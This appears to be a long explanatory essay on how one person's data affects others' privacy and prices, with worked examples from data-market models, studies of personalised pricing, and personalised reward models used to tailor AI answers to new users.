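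For the same reason, the mediator can sometimes lower the total, although the paper states a theorem that it never does. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and v is 0.5 for Ben and 1.2 for Ana. Without the mediator, only Ben sells. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 for the leak about him, minus 0.2 × 0.045 for the leak about Ana, or 0.241. With the mediator, it is still best for only Ben to sell, but his altered record leaks 0.414 about him, so the total is 0.5 × 0.414 = 0.207. The mediator prevents Ana's loss of 0.009, but altering Ben's record lowers his part of the total by 0.043.

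The mediator doesn't need to know how much anyone values privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues add in their slides that it doesn't need the exact correlations either, but it needs at least good estimates because the calculation uses them. Small errors do little damage. If the mediator took the correlation between Ana and Ben to be 0.8 instead of 0.9, Ben's altered record would leak only about 0.005 about Ana. The harder requirement is that Ana must give the record she wants to keep private to a mediator she trusts completely. For large populations, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a simpler version that uses group averages.

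They also mention a rule that would let each person decide whether a platform may use other people's data in the advertisements and services it shows her. Sun analyses a similar right for customers whose prices depend on other people's records, and finds that it does better than either banning the sharing of records or leaving it unrestricted.

One person's sale of data can affect others even when their data are uncorrelated. *Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) models such a case, in which a platform groups customers to keep a merchant from learning how much each would pay. Anyone who joins a group by selling her data changes the offers that the others receive. The paper considers taxes on data, prices that depend on how the platform will use the data, and unions that sell data on people's behalf.

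### What people know

Ana and Ben know how strongly their types are correlated. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting everyone know only how likely various correlations are, and reach similar results. They also allow for a platform that doesn't know how much each person values privacy. But people in these versions still have a good idea of how much others' records reveal, whereas Alice had no idea.

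In the example, wrongly believing that their types were unrelated would protect Ana and Ben. Each would demand 1, so the platform would have to pay 2 for information worth 1.254. It would buy nothing, and Ana and Ben would both end at 0. They accept a low price only because they correctly see that refusing would achieve little.

Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, reach a related conclusion about informed consent. In their model, a monopolist sells an online service and collects its users' data, which also lets it infer things about people who don't use the service. All consumers know this. Suppose, for illustration, that someone would gain 5 from using the service but lose 10 in privacy, and would still lose 6 in privacy by staying away. Using the service leaves her 1 better off than staying away, so she would pay up to 1 for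 it. If nobody else used it, she would lose no privacy by staying away, so she would refuse the service even if it were free.

The firm benefits from the harm to non-users, because that harm makes staying away less attractive. A monopolist normally charges so much that it serves too few people. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist can instead serve too many if the effect on non-users is large enough, and that it collects too much of the sensitive data that reveals things about others. Better information about privacy would not solve this, since the consumers in their model already have it.

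A rule that requires people to opt in wouldn't help either if the firm can offer a discount to those who do. Making the firm charge everyone the same price would help. If the effect on others is strong, regulators might also have to ban the collection of some kinds of data. Choi and colleagues add that many small websites that wouldn't gain from collecting data for their own use may start to collect it once a broker offers to buy and combine it.

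### Assumptions about privacy and benefits

The model treats any increase in the platform's error about a person as a gain in her privacy. This assumption fits someone who wants to keep her tastes to herself, but not the straight men whom a predictor wrongly flags as gay, because the model would count that mistake as a benefit to them.

It also leaves out who uses the data and why. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment in which people became less willing to share data when the recipient could make money by trading it with a third party. According to the paper, the results challenge models that treat privacy simply as secrecy. If people object to others profiting from their data, a platform might have to pay more than the formula predicts, even if it already knows most of what a record would reveal.

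In the model, a refusal reveals nothing about a person's type, because type doesn't affect the reasons for refusing. It did in the town ballot, but real cases probably vary. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* separates a taste for privacy itself from a wish to avoid the economic costs of being known. If people with more of one motive tend to have less of the other, those who refuse may not be the ones with the most to hide.

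Another simplification is that the model counts the benefits of data as the platform's gain. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their results would still hold if users received a share of these benefits directly. They also point out that some of the platform's gain may be revenue taken from other businesses, in which case the model overstates the benefits. But the model also leaves out benefits to people outside the market, such as patients helped by medical research that uses the data. If those benefits were large, closing the market could do harm even where the model shows a net gain from closing it.

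The direction of the price effect depends on whether having one person's record makes the other's less or more useful. Ana's and Ben's records are partial substitutes, so each makes the other less useful. *The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) shows that a firm can collect everyone's data for nothing if the records are perfect substitutes and people dislike what the firm learns. The paper also considers records that are useful only in combination. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a buyer's taste matches a seller's product, and tastes and products each come in two equally common types. Neither record alone reveals anything about the match, but a firm with both knows whether they match. It therefore needs both records and has to compensate both people in full for their loss of privacy.

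Ichihashi finds the opposite pattern when people benefit from what the firm learns. The firm would like to charge them for using their data, but it can't if their records are perfect substitutes. Each person knows that the firm will learn the same things without her record, so she gets the benefit for free, as people could have with Google's flu estimates.

### Evidence from experiments and from Europe

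In the model, sellers don't care how their sales affect anyone else. Friehe, Gerhards and Weber tested this assumption in *Keep them out of It!* (2025) by asking people how much they would accept for personal data when selling it could expose another participant to a less favourable price. According to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants asked for about €0.60 more if the sale would cost the other person €2 on average. The increase was about the same whether the harm was certain or only 50% likely, which suggests that people were following a moral rule rather than weighing costs.

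As a rough guide, €0.60 is 30% of the other person's loss. When Ben has already sold, Ana's sale raises the leak about him from 0.5 to 0.627, a loss to him of 0.254. If she counted 30% of that as her own loss, her price would rise from 0.444 to 0.52. If Ben did the same, the platform would pay 1.04 for information worth 1.254 and still make a profit, so in this example their concern for each other would raise the price but not prevent the harm. The platform would stop buying only if each of them counted at least about 72% of the other's loss.

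Friehe and colleagues also told some participants what another person had decided. On average, this made them more willing to provide data. The model would predict this if participants thought the other person's data had already revealed something about them, but they may equally have been following the other person's example. Asking participants to think about what was appropriate reduced their willingness to sell by 10% to 12.5%.

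Field evidence from Europe shows that one person's refusal to share data can increase what a platform learns about others, which the model rules out. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied an online travel intermediary after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, required websites to get users' consent. The number of consumers the intermediary could observe fell by 12.5%, but it could track the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more predictable and more valuable to advertisers. The loss of the most privacy-conscious people from the data seems to have made everyone else easier to predict.

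None of these studies measures how far other people's sales lower the price of a person's data. A direct test would ask people what they would accept for a record, let a firm buy records from others like them, tell them how accurately the firm could now predict their answers, and then ask them again.

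## Sellers who learn what customers will pay

In the market with Ana and Ben, the number v stood for whatever people lose when a platform learns about them. For example, a seller who knows how much a customer wants something can charge her more. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) calculates this loss from the prices themselves. In its model, other people's data can also help a customer by teaching her about her own tastes.

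### What a customer gains and loses

The model has a group of customers, a producer, and an intermediary such as a large platform. Each customer has only a rough idea of how much she would enjoy the product. This signal equals her true willingness to pay plus an error. The intermediary buys the customers' signals, sells them to the producer, and shares them with all the customers. It shares them with customers because, if the producer knew more than they did, they would read his prices as hints about the product. He would then earn less because he would have to adjust his prices to manage those hints.

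Suppose Cleo is considering a new coffee. The first sip is worth either 3 or 5 per kilo to her, with equal probability, and the value of more coffee falls by 1 with each kilo she buys. The producer has no costs. Without data, he charges 2 per kilo, half her average value.

If Cleo doesn't know which value is right, she buys 2 kilos. Her average surplus, the value of the coffee minus what she pays, is 2. If she finds out, she buys 1 kilo or 3, and her average surplus rises to 2.5. If the producer finds out too, he charges her 1.5 or 2.5, and her average surplus falls to 2.125. The average price is still 2, but she now pays the higher price when she wants more coffee.

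Whether shared data helps Cleo therefore depends on what she already knew about her taste. If she knew nothing, she gains 0.125 when she and the producer both learn it, but if she already knew it, she loses 0.375.

Signals usually settle only part of the uncertainty. Bergemann and colleagues write G for the share of the variation in a customer's willingness to pay that a set of signals explains. S stands for everyone's signals, Sᵢ for customer i's own signal and S₋ᵢ for everyone else's. If willingness to pay has a variance of 1, as in Cleo's case, the externality on customer i is:

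DEᵢ = ½ × (G(S) − G(Sᵢ)) − ⅜ × G(S₋ᵢ)

The term with ½ is her gain from learning more about her own taste, and the term with ⅜ is her loss from what the producer learns about it. The formula assumes that she does not share her own signal with the producer, so it measures only the effect of other people's data.

### Ten customers with the same taste

Suppose that ten customers would all value the coffee equally, and that their signals have independent errors with a variance of 0.25. One signal explains 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 of the variation. Errors partly cancel when signals are combined, so nine signals explain 0.973 and ten explain 0.976. The externality on each customer is:

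½ × (0.976 − 0.8) − ⅜ × 0.973 = −0.277

Each customer learns little more about her own taste because she already had a good idea of it. The producer learns much more, since it knew only the average taste before and now knows nearly everything about each customer's.

If a customer sells her own signal as well, the producer's share rises only from 0.973 to 0.976. This leaves her another 0.001 worse off, so the intermediary needs to pay her only that much. The data is worth ¼ × 0.976 = 0.244 per customer to the producer, and the intermediary can charge him all of it. The intermediary keeps about 0.243 per customer, while each customer ends up 0.277 worse off. As with Ana and Ben, other people's sales push the price of a record far below the harm the market does.

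The externality is negative here because the customers' own signals are accurate. With ten customers, it becomes positive once the variance of the errors exceeds about 4.2, when a customer's own signal explains less than a fifth of the variation. The sign of the externality in this model therefore depends on how much people already know about the product, although Sun writes that it is always the same in models of this type.

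### When people share the same error

Other people's data always helps if customers have unrelated tastes but make the same mistake. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of health data, where people have different needs for a therapy but perceive the risk in the same way. A frightening news story might make everyone overestimate their need by the same amount. If the average estimate is unusually high, each person can infer that the story probably influenced them too, and correct for it.

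Other people's needs are unrelated to hers, so the producer can't estimate her need from their signals alone, and G(S₋ᵢ) is 0. With ten people and an error variance of 0.25, all the signals together explain 0.929 of the variation in each person's need. The externality is ½ × (0.929 − 0.8) = +0.064.

However, the intermediary can't make money from this data. The producer can learn about a customer only if she sells her own signal, so she would want ⅜ × 0.929 = 0.348 for it, but the producer would pay only 0.232. In general, the intermediary profits from data with names attached only if other people's signals explain at least a third of what all the signals explain together.

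The failure of this market does no harm when errors are small, because sharing the data with the producer would lower the total. But if the variance of the errors were 4, sharing would raise the total by 0.238 per customer, and the intermediary would still lose 0.113 per customer. So this market can lead to too much data being traded when people have tastes in common, and too little when they have errors in common.

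### Why an intermediary may prefer anonymous data

If the intermediary removes the names, the producer learns how much customers want the product on average but not who wants it most, so he charges them all the same price. This makes the data less valuable to him, but Bergemann and colleagues prove that the intermediary earns more from it.

The table shows why, for ten customers who know their own tastes exactly and whose tastes have a correlation of 0.5. All figures are per customer.

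| | With names | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producer pays the intermediary | 0.250 | 0.138 |
| Intermediary pays the customer | 0.206 | 0.038 |
| Intermediary keeps | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Customer's result | −0.169 | −0.169 |

A customer who sells her data with her name on it lets the producer set a price just for her, so she wants a substantial payment. If she sells it anonymously, her data shifts the average only slightly, so she accepts less. An intermediary that collects the data anonymously gives up 0.112 in revenue but saves 0.169 in payments.

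The customers gain nothing from their anonymity. If one of them refused to sell, the producer could still estimate her taste from the other nine customers' data without knowing their names. Refusing would therefore leave her with −0.169 whether or not the data is anonymous, and the intermediary pays her just enough to match that. In the coffee example, anonymity would not change the prices either, because everybody has the same taste and the producer can learn it from the average.

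Anonymous data also gets cheaper per customer as the market grows. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the intermediary pays customers 0.375 in total whether there are ten of them or a million, while the producer's total payment grows from about 1.4 to about 125,000. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving people control over their own data isn't enough to make the market use it efficiently.

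In a large market, the intermediary earns even more by labelling the data by group, such as location, so the producer can charge each group a different price. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Uber and Amazon say they don't set prices for individuals but do vary them by place and time. They also find that the intermediary would keep names on data about which version of a product people like, since better matches benefit both customers and the producer. A shop might therefore learn that Cleo likes dark roasts without learning how much she would pay for them.

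The intermediary prefers anonymity only because it has to compensate people for what their data will cost them. If people gave their data away without realising that it could affect the prices they pay, the intermediary would earn 0.250 with names and 0.138 without.

### How one customer's record changes another's price

In Sun's example of the retailer and the insurer, disclosing one customer's record can change the price for people who have never dealt with the retailer. Each customer values the insurer's policy at either 3 or 1, and the insurer has no costs. Everyone buys if the price is 1, but only customers with the high value buy if it is 3. Charging 3 therefore earns more on average when the chance that a customer has the high value is above one third. Without any data from the retailer, that chance is 37.5%, so the insurer charges 3.

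The retailer can profit by getting the insurer to lower this price. It tells the insurer the identities of half the customers who value its premium product highly, and puts everyone else in one unlabelled group. A customer in that group has exactly a one-in-three chance of valuing the policy highly, so the insurer charges the group 1. The retailer can then sell membership of the group to customers who don't want the premium product. They would pay up to 0.5 for it, because each has a one-in-four chance of gaining 2 from the cheaper policy. The retailer's average revenue per customer rises from 1.5 to 1.75.

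Suppose Rob is one of the retailer's customers, and Dana and Emma have somewhat similar tastes. Before hearing about Rob, the insurer estimates that Dana has a 31.25% chance of a high value and charges her 1. It estimates Emma's chance at 35% and charges her 3.

The retailer has a 25% chance of identifying Rob as someone who values the premium product highly. If it does, the insurer raises its estimate for Dana to 37.5% and charges her 3. Otherwise, Rob is in the unlabelled group, the insurer lowers its estimate for Emma to just under 33%, and her price falls to 1. On average, Dana loses 0.188 and Emma gains 0.494.

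Disclosure can therefore harm only people whose estimate was at or below the threshold, and help only people whose estimate was above it. Sun finds that the combined loss to the customer and the insurer is greatest when disclosure moves the customer's estimate only just above the threshold. If Dana's tastes were twice as closely tied to Rob's, the combined loss to Dana and the insurer would shrink from 0.156 to 0.141, but Dana's own loss would grow from 0.188 to 0.219, and the insurer would gain more at her expense.

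### A veto over someone else's record

Sun considers a rule that lets Dana and Emma each forbid the insurer to use Rob's record in setting her price. If she does, the insurer must charge her what it would have charged without the record. Dana would use this veto and Emma would not. The table compares the veto with other rules, counting each woman's result together with the insurer's profit from her.

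| Rule | Dana | Emma | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | −0.156 | 0.503 | 0.347 |
| Ban on using Rob's record to price others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on what the retailer reveals | 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.503 | 0.503 |

Sun treats the ban as the literal reading of data minimisation, the principle that firms should use no more data than they need. A milder version would limit how much the retailer can reveal about Rob. If the insurer could never be more than two thirds sure that Rob values the premium product highly, its estimate for Dana would never rise above one third, and she would keep her low price. But the retailer would have to put Rob in the low-price group less often, so Emma would get the low price only half the time instead of three quarters.

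The veto does better because it applies a different rule to each person. A regulator doesn't need to know who gains or loses, because in this model using Rob's record benefits a customer in almost exactly the cases where it raises the total.

The law would have to enforce the veto, since the insurer earns more by using Rob's record even when this harms Dana. The result also assumes that the retailer uses its data only to win discounts for its customers. If the retailer could sell the data at a price equal to the profit it adds for the insurer, and people like Dana outnumbered people like Rob by more than four to one, the retailer would reveal everything about Rob.

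Competition could make the veto unnecessary. If customers could buy an equally good policy elsewhere for about 2.67 or less, the insurer would charge Rob a price of 1 without any data, so the retailer would have no reason to disclose his record.

### How a veto could work in practice

Dana would need to know the insurer's estimate of her to decide whether to use her veto. A simpler rule would make the insurer calculate one price with the retailer's data and one without, and charge the lower. In Sun's example, this has the same results as the veto. Dana always pays 1, and Emma pays 1 whenever Rob's record lowers her price. Neither of them has to understand how her tastes relate to Rob's.

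An automatic rule would also prevent the insurer from learning anything from a veto. In Sun's model a veto reveals nothing, because customers decide before they know how much they will value the policy. If they already knew, those with the high value would have more reason to veto, to avoid a price of 3. An insurer free to respond could then infer from a veto that a customer would pay more, much as Peppet expected car insurers to draw inferences from a driver's refusal to be monitored.

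But the insurer would have a reason to inflate the price it calculates without the data. An auditor could compare that price with the output of a model trained without the retailer's records. A regulator could also use market data for a broader check. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) gives formulas for the largest and smallest changes in consumers' surplus consistent with the prices and sales the regulator observes.

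A price "without the data" is harder to define. The insurer's starting estimate of 35% for Emma presumably also came from other people's records, such as those of its earlier customers. Removing all such records would leave the insurer with no basis for an estimate. A workable law would have to specify which sources people could veto, for example data from other companies but not the insurer's own sales records.

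Current American proposals mostly concern a customer's own data. In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asks businesses to disclose when a price is personalised, on what basis and with what types of data. It says customers could then protect themselves by browsing privately or shopping elsewhere. Private browsing would not help Dana, because Rob's record changed her price. The FTC also warns businesses to check that people consented to the collection of their data for this purpose, but Dana would still pay more if Rob consented. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* goes beyond disclosure and calls for consumers to control how their information affects prices, but Dana would need control over how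 Rob's information is used.

### Evidence from real prices

The FTC says nobody has a good understanding of how common personalised pricing is, but the tools for it exist. In January 2025, the agency found that the pricing firms it examined had worked with at least 250 clients, according to *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* (Hong, 2026). Such firms could use details as small as a shopper's mouse movements.

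Price differences alone don't prove that a seller is using personal data. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes a study in September 2025 in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same stores at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. Some prices differed by more than 20%, and nearly three quarters of the products had more than one price, according to a letter from Senator Klobuchar's office (2025). Instacart replied that it had assigned the prices at random and had not used shoppers' browsing history (Çıtak, 2025). *Groundwork’s President and CEO Reacts to FTC’s New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026), a statement from the campaign group behind the study, says that a public backlash forced Instacart to end the practice. Random tests can still affect people who weren't part of them, because the seller learns how much it can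 charge everyone else.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports an experiment at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. The researchers randomly offered 7,867 potential business customers monthly prices between $19 and $399 and recorded who subscribed. They used the results to train a model that took the answers a business gave when signing up, such as its location and the benefits it offered employees, and predicted how it would respond to a price. ZipRecruiter could then use the model to set a price for a business that had never bought anything from it.

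Dubé and Misra tested this on 5,315 new businesses. Average revenue per business was $22.57 at the old price of $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personalised prices of up to $499. Most of the increase came from what the earlier businesses had revealed as a group, which ZipRecruiter could have learned from anonymous data. A month after the first experiment, it raised its standard price to $249, so new customers paid more because of other businesses' choices even though the price was not personalised.

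Dubé and Misra estimated that fully personalised prices would raise profit by 19% and reduce customers' total surplus by 25% compared with the most profitable single price ($327), although 63% of businesses would get a lower price. With personalised prices capped at $499, the estimated loss of surplus was 2% compared with the $327 price, but 11% compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter actually charged.

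Limiting the types of information the model could use sometimes reduced customers' surplus further, so less data is not always better for them. The businesses could do little to influence their prices. They had to describe their vacancies to get suitable applicants, and the model used too many variables (133) for them to work out which answers would lower the price.

The Microeconomic Insights article *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a study of Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague, that found a similar division between winners and losers. In simulations based on the choices of 114,000 riders, personalised prices would leave 62.5% of riders better off than a single price for each trip, but would lower riders' total surplus by 2% to 3%. Riders would lose about a third of their surplus if the platform set prices itself instead of having drivers bid for each trip,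 as they do now. Charging everyone more for a faster pickup would earn the platform most of the extra profit it could make by tailoring prices to each rider's patience, without using riders' histories.

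## Reward models that adapt to a new user

ZipRecruiter used earlier customers' choices to predict how a new business would respond to a price. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers similarly use people's choices to predict which answers a new user will like. They train a reward model to score an AI system's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the system to give high-scoring answers.

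Most reward models give an answer the same score for every user. Newer ones can adapt to a user after seeing a few of her choices. They need only a few because they have already learned from other people's choices how tastes differ.

### From choices to scores

Raters usually see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a useful approximation of human preferences. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

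P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance, and if one answer scores a point higher, its chance is 73%.

To build the reward model, a developer replaces a language model's last layer so that the model produces a score instead of words. Training then adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. The penalty is 0.31 for a choice assigned a probability of 73%, and 1.31 for one assigned 27%.

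### When raters disagree

This method gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent two people who want different things. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer will disappoint the same 49% of people every time. A system that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity will disappoint everyone about half the time.

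A reward model that gives each option a single score for everyone can even contradict the majority's preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red, then green, then blue, and the other three prefer blue, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two. A reward model fitted to all these choices ranks the colours by their number of wins, a voting rule that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies as the Borda count. It puts red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

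Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the 15 choices gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, but the true figure is 40%. The error arises because everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score and therefore its predicted chance of beating blue.

### Features from raters, weights from the user

Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single score with several reward features. These are scoring dimensions that the model learns from many raters and weights differently for each user. The score of answer y to question x for person h is:

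r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The φs are the features, which are the same for everyone, and the ws are the person's own weights. During training, the model learns the features and every rater's weights together. The training data must show which choices came from the same rater, but it doesn't have to identify the rater. Nobody has to name the features in advance, and the raters don't have to be able to explain their tastes.

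When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights. There are perhaps 32 of these, compared with about two billion in the language model that computes the features.

Suppose a model has learned two features, brevity and warmth, and the average person gives each a weight of 1. A new user, Fay, has weights of 2 and −1, so she cares more about brevity than the average person does and dislikes warmth. If two answers are equally brief but one is warmer by one unit, the warmer answer scores 1 point higher under the average weights, which gives a predicted 73% chance that Fay will choose it. Under her own weights it scores 1 point lower, so the true chance is 27%.

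The system can learn this by asking her which of two answers she prefers. Suppose it shows her four pairs that differ by one unit of warmth, and she picks the cooler answer in three of them. The warmth weight that makes these choices most probable is ln(1/3), or −1.10. It then shows her eight pairs that differ by one unit of brevity, and she picks the briefer answer in seven. This gives a brevity weight of ln(7), or 1.95. After these 12 choices, the fitted weights are close to her true ones.

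These pairs might all have been recipes. The features can score an answer on any subject, so the system can now predict which letter of condolence or explanation of a tax rule she would prefer. It can also handle pairs that differ in both features, which it never showed her:

| How answer A differs from answer B | Chance she picks A: population weights | Fitted weights | Her true weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
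| Warmer | 73% | 25% | 27% |
| Briefer and cooler | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Briefer and warmer | 88% | 70% | 73% |

Fay made 12 choices about recipes. The reward model used the raters' data to identify brevity and warmth as what mattered in those choices, and to recognise both in a letter of condolence.

In this example her choices happened to match her tastes closely. She had a 29% chance of picking the cooler answer all four times, and the formula would then have made her warmth weight infinitely negative. One safeguard is a penalty for moving a weight away from the population's value. If the penalty is half the square of the distance, three cool choices out of four lower her warmth weight only to 0, so the system predicts a 50% chance that she picks the warmer answer. Lowering that to 30% would take 40 choices in the same proportion. Starting from other people's tastes protects against flukes,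 but it also slows the correction for someone who is unlike them.

### Why the number of raters matters

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's performance on its raters can differ from its performance on everyone it might serve. They measure performance as an average penalty like the one above, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two averages is no more than:

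(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

m is the number of raters and n is the number of choices each makes. A is how much the penalty varies, on average, across one person's choices, and B is how much the average penalty varies between people.

Collecting more choices from each rater shrinks A/n but doesn't change B, because even with unlimited choices from each rater, the developer would know only about those raters, and other people may be different. Adding raters shrinks the whole expression towards zero. The table shows the bound when A is 0.05, B is 0.02 and δ is 5%.

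| Raters | Choices per rater | Total choices | Bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.015 |

A thousand people who make one choice each give a better guarantee than a hundred people who make a thousand choices each. But this bound applies to a model that already exists. To learn the model's features, a developer needs several choices from the same rater, because a single choice can't show which tastes go together.

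The formula gives an upper limit, so the real gap may be much smaller. A small gap means that, on average, the model does about as well for newcomers as for raters. It could still do badly for both, and some newcomers may fare much worse than the average. The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve, but paid raters may have unusual tastes.

Even so, the bound helps show whose data makes Fay predictable. The system can predict her choices even if she wasn't one of the raters. If one of 1,000 raters who made ten choices each had refused, the bound would have risen by only about 0.05%. For the same reason, training the features with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one person's record, would do little to stop the system from predicting her. Her own refusal matters more when the system asks her for the choices that set her weights.

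### Tests on artificial and real users

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to discover useful features from the raters' choices alone. Given ten choices from each of 500 users who were not part of training, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. In related tests, accuracy rose with the number of raters.

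They also tried features from a model trained without data on which choices came from the same rater. Adapting those features' weights to a newcomer did no better than using one average score for everybody. The valuable part of the raters' data was therefore the link between each person's choices. Removing the raters' names would preserve this link, so newcomers would be no harder to predict.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar method, called PReF, on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was the default from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version tailored to those weights. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval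 57.4% to 76.6%).

The volunteers compared the tailored answers only with GPT-4o's default answers, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would have liked. A stronger test would also have included answers tailored to somebody else.

In this experiment, PReF's features came not from human raters but from a language model playing 84 invented users, each with two traits, such as liking concise answers. The features still worked for real people. In tests with simulated choices, a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much of that user's data to perform as well as PReF. Fifteen questions chosen to be the most informative were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

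A few choices can also be more useful than a person's own description of what she wants. Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM, a data set in which about 1,500 people from many countries judged AI answers and described how they would like an AI system to behave. A language model given these descriptions produced answers that beat the default 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But a language model simulated the choices and judged the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the test with volunteers.

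### How much the user's own choices add

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, a method that makes it possible to distinguish between what a system learns from other people and what it learns from the user. During training, the method treats each rater as a new user. It adjusts a shared set of starting weights using a few of her choices and checks the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the features so that the next adjustment will work better.

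The researchers used 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations each. They trained on half of the participants and treated the other half as newcomers. A general-purpose reward model predicted the newcomers' choices correctly 59.5% of the time. Training on the other participants' choices, without any personalisation, raised this to 64.2%. Meta Reward Modeling, which also used about three conversations from each newcomer, reached 64.9%. Other people's PRISM data therefore added 4.7 percentage points, and Meta Reward Modeling added a further 0.7, some of which may come from its different training method rather than the newcomers' own choices.

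The last step added a little more when each newcomer supplied more data. On judgements about summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each newcomer, the three figures were 62.6%, 67.8% and 69.0%. Several rival methods that gave each user separate weights did worse on PRISM than the single shared score, probably because they fitted those weights to too few choices.

*P-GenRM* (2026) reports a much larger contribution from the user's own choices. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, the model's accuracy was 59.8% with one choice from each user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth choice made no difference. Adding information from groups of similar users raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 74.3%. The model had also learned from other people how to interpret a user's choices, so these figures don't measure what those choices would reveal on their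 own.

The balance also depends on how much the system could guess before she made any choices. A cold start is when a system must serve someone with little or no data about them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for cold starts on simulated users, using questions about medicine, mathematics, social situations and common sense. On its scale, an answer that ignores the user's preferences scores 0, and one written with full knowledge of them scores 100.

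Answers written for the average user scored between 72 and 82, depending on the subject. Asking each user five questions raised the scores to between 77 and 87. An assistant could therefore serve many users fairly well without asking them anything, so giving the average user's answers is one option when a user withholds her data.

Even the gain from the five questions depended on other people's data. The system had learned from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together. When one simulated user firmly rejected a conversational tone, the system inferred that she probably wanted formality and asked next about formal definitions. Without these correlations, asking questions was barely better than using the population average, however many the system asked, because each user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 possibly relevant preferences and most questions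 would have missed them.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) explicitly bases its predictions for a new user on particular past users. Its system estimates the probability that the new user resembles each past user, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer. It then uses the past users' recorded choices to predict the new user's choices.

A longer history from the new user still helps. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), patterns learned from other users supplied much of the personalisation when a new user had only one record. Using the user's full history raised the system's score on a classification task from 0.560 to 0.621 out of 1.

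### Users with unusual tastes

Other people's data is less useful for someone whose tastes are rare. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst-served 10% of PRISM newcomers was only about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This figure is hard to interpret, because each person had few test choices and some would score badly by chance. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

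*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it groups users by how common their tastes are. It uses two data sets, PersonalLLM and DSP, adapted so that some tastes are rare. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, it is three types of user, each making up 5% of the total. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

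| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score for everybody | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

GPO did worse than guessing for both minorities, even though it adapts to each user. Training minimises the total penalty over all choices, and mistakes about a small group add little to the total. A model can therefore do well overall while giving minority users the answers the majority would like.

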